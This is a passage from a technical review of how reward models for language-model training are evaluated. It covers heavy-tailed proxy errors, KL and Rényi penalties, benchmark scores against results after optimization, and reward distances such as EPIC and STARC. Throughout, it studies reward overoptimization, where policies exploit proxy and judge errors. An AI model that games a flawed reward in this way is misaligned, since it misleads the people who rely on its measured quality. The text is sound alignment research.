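A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. A policy can then achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

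Suppose the starting policy's responses have proxy scores above $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, and the high scores are all errors. If a new policy behaves the same way except that one time in 1,000 it gives a response scoring above 10,000, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.09. If it instead gives a response scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the average again rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.01. The true reward hardly changes, since the policy is almost the same as before. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

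Best-of-n can also fail this way. Kwa and colleagues also studied an optimizer that accepts only responses above a proxy threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started, because most of the accepted responses then owe their high scores to error.

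Results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Without independence, light tails are not enough. In the model of Yano and colleagues, all scores have light tails, yet best-of-n performance still declines because the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones.

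Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, suggest replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

the logarithm of the coverage measure that Huang and colleagues use. In the example with $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, the two policies with KL divergences of 0.09 and 0.01 have Rényi divergences of about 86 and 977, so a Rényi limit would rule out both. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty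 did. They also show that the expected proxy reward of best-of-n grows only like a power of $\log n$, but this by itself doesn't protect the true reward.

Heavy tails may be uncommon in current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 and gain only 0.026 in average reward. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They also note that capping the reward is a simple remedy.

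### Why rare errors can wait

Shang and colleagues found that, for a limited time, errors on very improbable responses hardly affect policy-gradient training. The results on heavy tails concern which policies exist within a KL limit, and a training run may never reach those policies, so the two findings need not conflict. Kwa and colleagues themselves say the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

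The bad response with a score of 20 makes up 99.4% of the optimal policy's output under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. But policy-gradient training can take a long time to find it, because each response's logit moves in proportion to its probability, which is one in a million here. Suppose there is only one ordinary response, and a tabular policy follows exact gradients without a KL penalty. The bad response then needs about 26,000 units of training time to reach a probability of one half. By comparison, a response that starts at 10% and scores one point more than its only rival reaches 90% after about 13 units. A developer who stops after 100 units would not notice the error. If a service instead answered a million such prompts with best-of-1,000, it would return the bad response about 1,000 times.

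Shang and colleagues' analysis of this protection covers one prompt at a time and assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, which rules out heavy tails. The protection also requires the wrongly scored responses to be extremely rare at the start of training. A single strange response may be that rare, but responses affected by a broad fault, such as a preference for long answers, probably aren't. Slightly long answers are common from the start, so training can reinforce them and gradually move to lengths that the starting policy almost never produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran PPO long enough for the true reward to fall.

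## Do benchmark scores predict results after optimization?

A developer who needs a reward model usually starts from a public ranking. That ranking is useful only if higher-scoring reward models also give better results in best-of-n or in training. To test this, researchers take a set of reward models, use each in the same way, and check whether the benchmark scores correlate with the results. The correlations they report range from 0.87 to below zero.

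### What RewardBench 2 measures

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 questions in six domains.

| Domain | Questions | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
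| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | They drift away from the question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones |

In the first five domains, a reward model earns a point if it scores the one right answer above all three wrong ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties question counts nearly five times as much as a Focus question. Some of the wrong answers are artificial. For example, the researchers produced off-topic answers by having a language model answer a slightly altered question. A policy in training may make quite different mistakes.

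The benchmark was hard when it was released. The best score was 77.2, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. It scored only 55.3 on precise instructions, and no other model scored higher on them. Scores have since risen, and *PoEM* (2026) reports 84.1 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

### Scores track selection, but PPO results level off

For the best-of-n test, Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example responses. The prompts came from seven public tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. Because every reward model scored the same responses, testing another one took little compute. This experiment produced the correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average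 result. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code well.

A high correlation is plausible here because a perfect ranker would always pick the best response in best-of-n sampling, and because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality. The researchers had trained many of them, including some weak ones, using different data and settings.

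PPO requires a new training run for each reward model, so the researchers tested only 17. All runs started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine public tests. A version that its developers had trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version. If a reward model has the same, independent chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one, scores of 49.8 and 68.5 correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 79% and 88%. A developer could therefore almost halve the number of misranked pairs and see no clear benefit after PPO.

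Results dropped well below this level when the reward model and the policy did not match. Some of the reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but got its later training from a different developer. These reward models often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. A second run with a weaker KL penalty gave the same result. Results dropped less when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the PPO run used. Under best-of-16, the benchmark scores still predicted the results.

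Part of the leveling off may come from the prompts. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote a group of eight answers to each question, and in 57% of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong. The policy can learn little about correctness from such a group, however accurate the reward model is. One of the study's two rewards tracked the true accuracy of the policy's answers about twice as closely as the other, but this advantage could matter only in the remaining 43% of groups.

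### Human votes on models trained with DPO

Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick et al., 2024) is an older benchmark, but it is still unusual in that people judged the trained policies. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own question. The other contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, graded as right or wrong using answer keys and programs.

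The validation of the benchmark used 8,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nine reward models ranked the responses, and each model's rankings were used to build a separate set of preference pairs. The chosen response in each pair was the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response came from a random position in the ranking. DPO training on each set produced nine policies, which were placed on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified models and received 12,190 votes.

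The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points. On this scale, the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The starting model was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, had brought no improvement.

Accuracy on the human votes correlated with these ratings at 0.77, more than any other measure, including accuracy on the graded responses. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, although the researchers had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high scores on it. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they saw as a hint that those developers had tuned their models to the original version.

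The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Both the benchmark's votes and the final ratings also came from visitors to the same website, so a reward model that gave high scores to the style those visitors preferred would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues corrected the ratings for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, while those with the graded responses did not change.

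*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In a simulated setting, accuracy had only a weak positive relationship with results after optimization. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different losses of true reward under both best-of-n and PPO. The earlier best-of-n example with two swapped pairs shows how this can happen. The way the researchers measured accuracy also strongly affected how well it predicted the results.

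### Equal scores and opposite results

Lai and colleagues observed the clearest case of benchmark scores failing to predict a collapse during training. They compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, which the researchers split into pairs, the judges scored 87.9% and 88.5%. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when it trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge. When it trained with RRM-32B, its reward also rose steadily, but its scores on outside tests collapsed.

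On the three benchmarks, 37–62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a judge might correctly prefer a comforting reply, but because it uses bullet points. Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, the share of pairs in which the verdict is correct and the reason is sound. Across the judges they tested, the correlation with the average quality of the trained policies was 0.92 to 0.96 for this score and 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

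That contrast depends heavily on a single run. The comparison appears to cover seven judges. Six of the policies trained with them have published scores, and the seventh collapsed. Among the six, the correlation with policy quality is 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. So accuracy ranked the successful runs fairly well but did not predict the collapse, which may be the more important failure for a developer.

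The fidelity score has practical limits too. It can't be computed for a reward model that returns only a number, because there are no reasons to check. It also relies on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons for most of the pairs and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

In their online DPO experiments with story-writing policies, Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 points on a scale like Chatbot Arena's, and in five of the eight comparisons the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

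The researchers also saved copies of a reasoning judge at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The copy from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate copy from step 300.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained the best policy. Late in training, the larger judge gave nearly the same score to all four answers in every group the researchers examined, which left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. The smaller judge's scores still varied. The researchers examined only eight groups per judge, but the result fits the earlier theory about reward variance. A test on fixed answers from other models would not have revealed the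 problem.

### Improvements that carried over to training

Some better reward models do produce better policies. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proposes a way to write better scoring criteria and trains three small Qwen policies with GRPO on the criteria from several methods. Its own criteria did best on the rubric benchmarks and also produced the best policies overall. However, GPT-4.1-mini judged the policies during training and GPT-4.1 evaluated them afterward. If these two related models share a bias, a policy that exploited it would also look good in the evaluation.

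*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports smaller gains. Its new reward model did better than two established ones in offline tests. The policy trained with it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 73.6 for the policy trained with one of the older models. On Arena-Hard v2, a much harder test, the scores were 2.0 and 1.3.

A reward model's size can be a useful guide when other conditions stay the same. Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy still benefited when they enlarged its verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Size is a much weaker guide when comparing reward models from different developers. For example, the 340-billion-parameter model had a poor result on Chatbot Arena.

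*Personalized RewardBench* reports that it predicts results after optimization better than two earlier benchmarks for personal preferences. Each of its pairs contains two good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's wishes. The researchers used six reward models with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, first for best-of-16 and then for PPO without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the two earlier benchmarks.

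These correlations are too low to show that the benchmark works. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Each accuracy was measured on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, but more pairs can't make up for having only six reward models.

As in the study by Lai and colleagues, one model causes most of the mismatch. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, but gave the second-best results in both uses. Without it, the rank correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. This may be because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the benchmark's answers, while the policy was a tiny model whose answers look very different. A reward model could be poor at comparing two polished answers but still good at picking the best of 16 weak ones.

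### Counting only the errors that do harm

Perhaps accuracy predicts training results poorly because it also counts benign errors, such as wrong scores for responses that stay below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues try to leave these out with a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Each test example has a better response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$. Let $\bar V(x)$ be the average proxy score of responses that the policy itself gives to the prompt. The reward model passes the example if

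$$\max_k\, r(x, y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\; \bar V(x) \,\big\}.$$

Ordinary accuracy uses the same condition without $\bar V(x)$. Suppose the policy's responses score 1.0 on average, and the reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because 0.6 is below the policy's average. If the worse response scored 1.4, both measures would count an error.

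The exemption is sometimes too broad. If the better response in the example is the best one available, its score of 0.2 does harm. The measure can't detect this because a test example shows only which response is better, not how good it is.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. They chose reward models with widely different RewardBench 2 scores and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. For each policy, they calculated the rank correlation between each accuracy measure and the gain in true reward. They also calculated the regret from choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. For example, if the best reward model raised the true reward by 0.30 and the chosen one raised it by 0.24, the regret would be 20%.

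Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and lower regret than ordinary accuracy. But no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation below about 0.56 could easily be due to chance, so the result for any single policy is weak evidence. The advantage over ordinary accuracy is more convincing because it also appeared with other prompts, with a different simulated true reward, and when a GPT model judged the finished policies.

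Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not reliably improve the predictions, so errors on rare responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts poorly. The choice of test examples mattered more, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted results after optimization much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. This agrees with the drop Malik and colleagues saw when a reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy.

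### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Use of the scores | Reward models | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Seven public tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7 | Eight public tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-16 | 6 | Language-model judge | 0.26 |
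| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 6 | Language-model judge | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 13 | Simulated true reward | Below 0.4 |

**Range of quality.** A correlation shrinks when a study compares only reward models of similar quality. Suppose accuracy and results have a correlation of $c$ across a broad set of reward models, and a second study covers only a fraction $u$ of that spread in accuracy. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the second study will find

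$$\frac{u\,c}{\sqrt{1 - c^2 + u^2c^2}}.$$

With $c = 0.87$, the correlation is 0.51 for a third of the spread and 0.33 for a fifth. The judges in the study by Lai and colleagues all had accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3% on one of the benchmarks, so the study was a weak test of how well plain accuracy predicts results. A benchmark can therefore be good at eliminating bad reward models and nearly useless for choosing among the best ten. But a narrow range can't explain the low correlations that Shang and colleagues found, because they deliberately chose reward models of very different quality.

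When a learned model stands in for the true reward in judging finished policies, its blind spots affect the result. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one policy's outputs at its peak rating began with the same line, yet the model that served as the true reward rated them highly. When they used a different judge model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies from verdict-only judges won only 42, so their main result may depend on which model served as the true reward. Shang and colleagues used the same model for the labels that measured accuracy and the scores that measured results, so disagreement between the two standards can't explain the low correlations they found.

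**Training length and choice of checkpoint.** Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, over several training settings. By this measure, a reward model that improves the policy for a while and then ruins it looks as good as one that stays reliable. This could account for some of the leveling off. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a policy optimized against a trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and ended at 501. When they used the same judge before its training, the policy had a lower peak but a higher final rating of 542.

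Picking the best checkpoint is reasonable for a developer who has an independent test of quality, such as problems with an answer key. Without one, the developer sees only a rising proxy reward and may well stop training too late. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues avoided much of this risk because the reward models labeled a fixed set of responses from the starting policy and did not score the policy's later responses.

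### Testing with the policy itself

The results on matching prompts and model lineage suggest testing a reward model on the policy that will train with it. Running best-of-n before training is one way to do this that takes little compute. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the six reward models ranked in almost the same order under best-of-16 and PPO (rank correlation 0.94), so best-of-16 would have predicted the PPO results far better than any of the benchmarks did. But it would have failed to predict them in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, where the mismatched reward models did well in best-of-16 and badly in PPO.

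*PoEM* offers another approach, which combines policies already trained on other reward models to approximate the policy that training on a new one would produce. Developers can then examine the combined policy directly. In one test, the new reward model was the one with a RewardBench 2 score of 84.1, and the existing policies came from five smaller reward models of the same family, with scores of 61 to 76. The combined policy achieved the full gain in the new model's reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the policy that training actually produced than a second training run was.

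This was a favorable case because all six reward models were trained on the same preference data. A weighted sum of the five smaller models' scores explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores for the same prompt. For nine reward models from other developers, the figure was only 55%. The method also predicts only what the policy will become, so the developer still needs a way to judge whether people will like the policy's answers.

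## Can one quality score be coherent?

A leaderboard gives each reward model one number. To ask whether such a number can be right for every use, let a use $u$ consist of an optimizer, a starting policy and a budget, such as the number of draws or the length of training. Let $R_u(r)$ be the expected true reward that results from using the reward $r$ in this way. A score $Q$ is coherent if, for any two rewards,

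$$R_u(r_1) > R_u(r_2)\ \text{ for some use } u \;\Longrightarrow\; Q(r_1) > Q(r_2).$$

A reward with an equal or higher score then never gives a worse result. Requiring this only for strictly higher scores would not be enough, since a $Q$ that gave every reward the same score would meet the requirement. If one reward gives a better result than another in one use and a worse result in a second use, no coherent score exists, because each would need a higher score than the other.

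### Two rewards that trade places

The earlier example has four responses with starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Proxy C scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so it ranks every pair correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. A new proxy, D, scores them 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 1. D scores the best response far above the others but ranks the other three in reverse order, so its ranking accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

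Best-of-4 with C averages 2.08. With D, it also returns response 4 whenever the sample contains it, which happens with probability 0.344. But when response 4 is missing, D scores the worst available response highest. Overall, best-of-4 with D returns response 1 with probability $0.9^4 - 0.5^4 = 0.594$ and averages only 1.10. C is better for every $n$ above 1.

Policy-gradient training reverses the order of C and D. At the start of training, the logit of response 4 rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.111) = 0.089$ under D and $0.1 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.002$ under C. After 20 units of training time, the policy trained on D earns 2.79 and the one trained on C earns 1.05. So $Q$ would have to be higher for C than for D under best-of-4, but lower under training.

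The best-of-n half of the example assumes only independent draws. The training half assumes a single prompt, a tabular policy, exact gradients, very small steps, no KL penalty and a fixed training time. The general theorem by Razin and colleagues also allows a KL penalty if its weight is below a limit that depends on the starting policy.

Reward models that perform similarly under one optimizer can also perform differently under another in real training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several reward models with 3 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the true reward. It reports that a standard Bradley-Terry model and two alternatives performed similarly in best-of-n, but that the policies trained on the two alternatives with PPO quickly got worse because of overoptimization, not slow learning.

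### What rescaling and longer training change

C's scores are on a very small scale, which a developer could correct by multiplying them by 30. The scores would then be 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.30 over the starting policy's responses, the same as D's. The table shows the expected true reward for each proxy.

| Use | C | C × 30 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
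| Policy gradient, 4 units of time | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Policy gradient, 20 units of time | 1.05 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Policy gradient, unlimited time | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| KL-penalized optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.28 |

Rescaling removes most of C's disadvantage, but which signal is better still depends on the optimizer. The enlarged C beats D in best-of-4 and in short training, but D is still ahead after 20 units. By then, training mostly has to separate response 4 from the next-highest-scoring response. This goes faster with D because the gap between their scores is about 1, compared with 0.3 under the enlarged C. D reaches 2.79 in 20 units, while the enlarged C takes about 36 and the original C more than 1,000.

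Unlimited training without a KL penalty removes the difference, since all three proxies rank response 4 highest. With a penalty, a difference remains however long training lasts. At $\beta = 1$, D does better than the original C but slightly worse than the enlarged C. At $\beta = 0.1$, the enlarged C reaches 2.90 and D reaches 3.00, though the two policies are then at different distances from the starting policy.

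### The true reward as a target and as a teacher

No proxy is a better target than the true reward. None can beat it in best-of-n, and a policy that fully maximizes the true reward earns as much of it as any policy can. One might therefore argue that a universal scale must exist, with the true reward at the top.

But the enlarged C is the true reward multiplied by 0.3, and D still trained a better policy in 20 units of time. Razin and colleagues saw a similar early lead for a proxy in their experiments, and Shang and colleagues proved that such a lead can grow without limit.

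*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that exact policy gradient can temporarily move a policy away from the best response. In its example, the second-best response starts out twice as likely as the best one, and many worthless responses share the remaining probability. As training takes probability from the worthless responses, the second-best response pulls further ahead of the best one until it is exponentially more likely. The expected reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. The reward scores every response correctly, so the delay in reaching the best response comes from how the policy learns.

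Ranking the true reward first would also fix only the top position on the scale. A developer usually has to choose between imperfect proxies, and their ranking can still change with the optimizer.

### Scores for one planned use

For a fixed use $u$, the result $R_u(r)$ is a coherent score because it puts all rewards in one order. The use has to specify the optimizer, the starting policy and the budget. In the table, changing only the budget reverses the order of D and the enlarged C. The budget also matters in selection, as in the earlier best-of-n example with swapped responses. Razin and colleagues proved that changing the starting policy can also reverse the order of rewards.

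A developer who plans several uses can average the results, weighted by how often each use occurs. This also gives a single number, but the winner depends on the weights. If the only uses are best-of-4 and 20 units of training, C has the higher average when best-of-4 gets more than 64% of the weight, and D does otherwise.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the obvious way to measure such a score, running the optimizer and judging the result, can make a bad reward look good because the test never exposed its faults. Suppose a user prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3, but the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent reaches outcome 1 in the test, so the reward looks perfect. If outcome 1 later becomes unavailable, the same reward leads the agent to outcome 3, which the user likes least.

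### Distances with worst-case guarantees

Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare rewards without training a policy. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. In a task with many steps, one such difference is potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the run starts. When a language model gives one complete response to each prompt, removing shaping amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score.

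EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$d_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. When the coverage distribution is the starting policy's responses, C is at distance 0 from the true reward and D is at distance 0.42.

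A small distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the proxy:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|r^*\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

$\|r^*\|_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures how much more often the optimal policies for the proxy and for the true reward visit a situation than it appears in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy is always in a situation that makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 100 and the guarantee is correspondingly weak.

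Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In a simulated maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when they measured it on random movements and 0.00005 on an expert's path, because neither often came near the spot. A mixture of the two behaviors visited the spot and gave a distance of 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

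A wider coverage distribution also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's adjustment step applies learned rewards to situations unlike their training data, where their scores are inaccurate.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), the family of distances by Skalse and colleagues that the bounded-error view relies on, ignores one more kind of difference than EPIC does. When an action can have several outcomes, the reward can be raised for one outcome and lowered for another without changing the action's average reward. This doesn't affect the order of policies, so STARC's distance between the original and changed rewards is zero, whereas EPIC's may be positive. Skalse and colleagues also object to the $\|r^*\|_2$ in EPIC's bound. The true reward can contain large numbers even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same expected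 return, and the bound then allows a loss as large as the whole difference between them. STARC's bound instead expresses the loss as a share of that difference.

STARC's lower bound on regret is compatible with a remark by Gleave and colleagues that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments, because STARC measures distance for one given environment. Their remark holds because in some environments every policy earns the same reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both an upper and a lower bound on regret must agree with STARC up to constant factors. In their tests on small random environments, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

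*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) interprets a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards order policies in almost the same way if their distance is near 0, and in almost the opposite way if it is near 1. Most pairs of rewards are unrelated, with a distance near 0.5. On the prompt with four responses, C is at distance 0 and D is at 0.34.

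Such a distance is a single number with a precise meaning, but it doesn't meet the definition of a coherent score. C's distance of 0 guarantees that moving to a policy that C rates at least as highly never lowers the true reward. It doesn't guarantee that training will move the policy far in the time available, and training with C for 20 units of time raised the true reward by only 0.05.

### Low error and high regret

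Developers can't calculate these distances without the true reward, so they usually measure a reward model's average error on labeled examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution, an average error close enough to zero on the training data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which the optimized policy can still have high regret, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't always prevent this.

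Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that shows what else matters. Let $q$ be the distribution from which a developer draws responses for experts to label. If KL-penalized training reaches its optimum, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; M\; \mathrm{Var}_{q}(r^* - r).$$

The regret here includes the KL penalty. The variance measures only how the error differs between responses, since a constant error doesn't affect the result of optimization. $M$ is a coverage factor, the largest ratio of a response's probability after optimization to its probability under $q$, whether the optimization is against the proxy, the true reward or any weighted average of the two. A small error is reassuring only if $M$ isn't large.

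Their example has one good response and many bad ones. The good response has a true reward and a proxy score of 0, while each bad response has a true reward of −1 and a proxy score of, say, 1. If the starting policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 draws, the proxy's mean squared error is $0.0001 \times 2^2 = 0.0004$. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimized policy gives a bad response 69% of the time. With labels from the starting policy, $M$ is about 6,900.

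More labels of the same kind help little. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad responses and each label corrects only its own response. According to the theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues, even after 700,000 labels on the starting policy's responses, the optimized policy still has a 95% chance of giving bad responses at least 21% of the time. They propose labeling mainly the responses that the policy would write after optimization against the current proxy, with extra weight on the rarer ones. With this method, about 1,540 labels have a 95% chance of correcting every bad response. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the proxy, which a developer usually can't check. But it did reduce overoptimization in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy.

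Even the guarantee depends on how the developer uses the reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which always takes the response with the highest estimated reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for errors in the estimate. The greedy policy's bound requires data on every response that might rank first under some plausible reward. The pessimistic policy's bound requires data only on the responses the best policy would choose. This can be a far weaker requirement, but the pessimistic policy is harder to implement.

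### Rewards that are better for every use

A developer can also give up on ordering every pair. One reward then ranks above another only if

$$R_u(r_1) \ge R_u(r_2) \quad \text{for every planned use } u,$$

with a strict difference for at least one of them. This is a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unordered, such as C and D.

It does order some useful pairs of verifiers. For example, if a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, reversing its verdicts at random 12.5% of the time produces a noisier version that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. However hard the question is, the noisier version succeeds less often in selection for any number of draws, and gives a smaller average gap between right and wrong answers in GRPO with large groups. A developer can therefore discard it without deciding how to use the verifier. The strict and lenient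 verifiers compared earlier stay unordered, because GRPO learned faster from the strict one on hard questions and from the lenient one on easy ones.

The order requires all scores to be on a common scale. Otherwise, twice the true reward would rank above the true reward, because it selects the same responses and trains the policy twice as fast in the model with exact gradients. The order also depends on which uses are included. Adding an optimizer, policy or budget can only remove comparisons, so including every conceivable use would leave few reward signals that could be ranked against each other.

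Skalse and colleagues use a similar partial order to compare data sources in their work on invariance. One source is more informative than another if it rules out every reward the other does, and some others too. That order shows which kind of data to collect, but not which of two trained reward models is better.

### Profiles and the case for a single number

A developer could publish several measures instead of one score and let users pick those that matter for their optimizer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls for broader evaluation of this kind because reward models of similar accuracy have produced very different policies. It also recommends testing how subtle changes in a response affect a reward model's score.

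A short profile can still mislead. The enlarged C and D have the same reward variance under the starting policy, and C has twice the accuracy, so C looks better on those two measures. But D leads after 20 units, and predicting that would also require knowing the gap between the best response and its closest rival. On real prompts, a developer seldom knows which response is best.

The case for a single score requires only that a higher score usually means a better result. The counterexample doesn't refute this, because it uses two rewards built to disagree. A real reward model that makes many more mistakes than another will often be worse in most uses, so an imperfect average can guide the choice between them, especially when the candidates differ widely.

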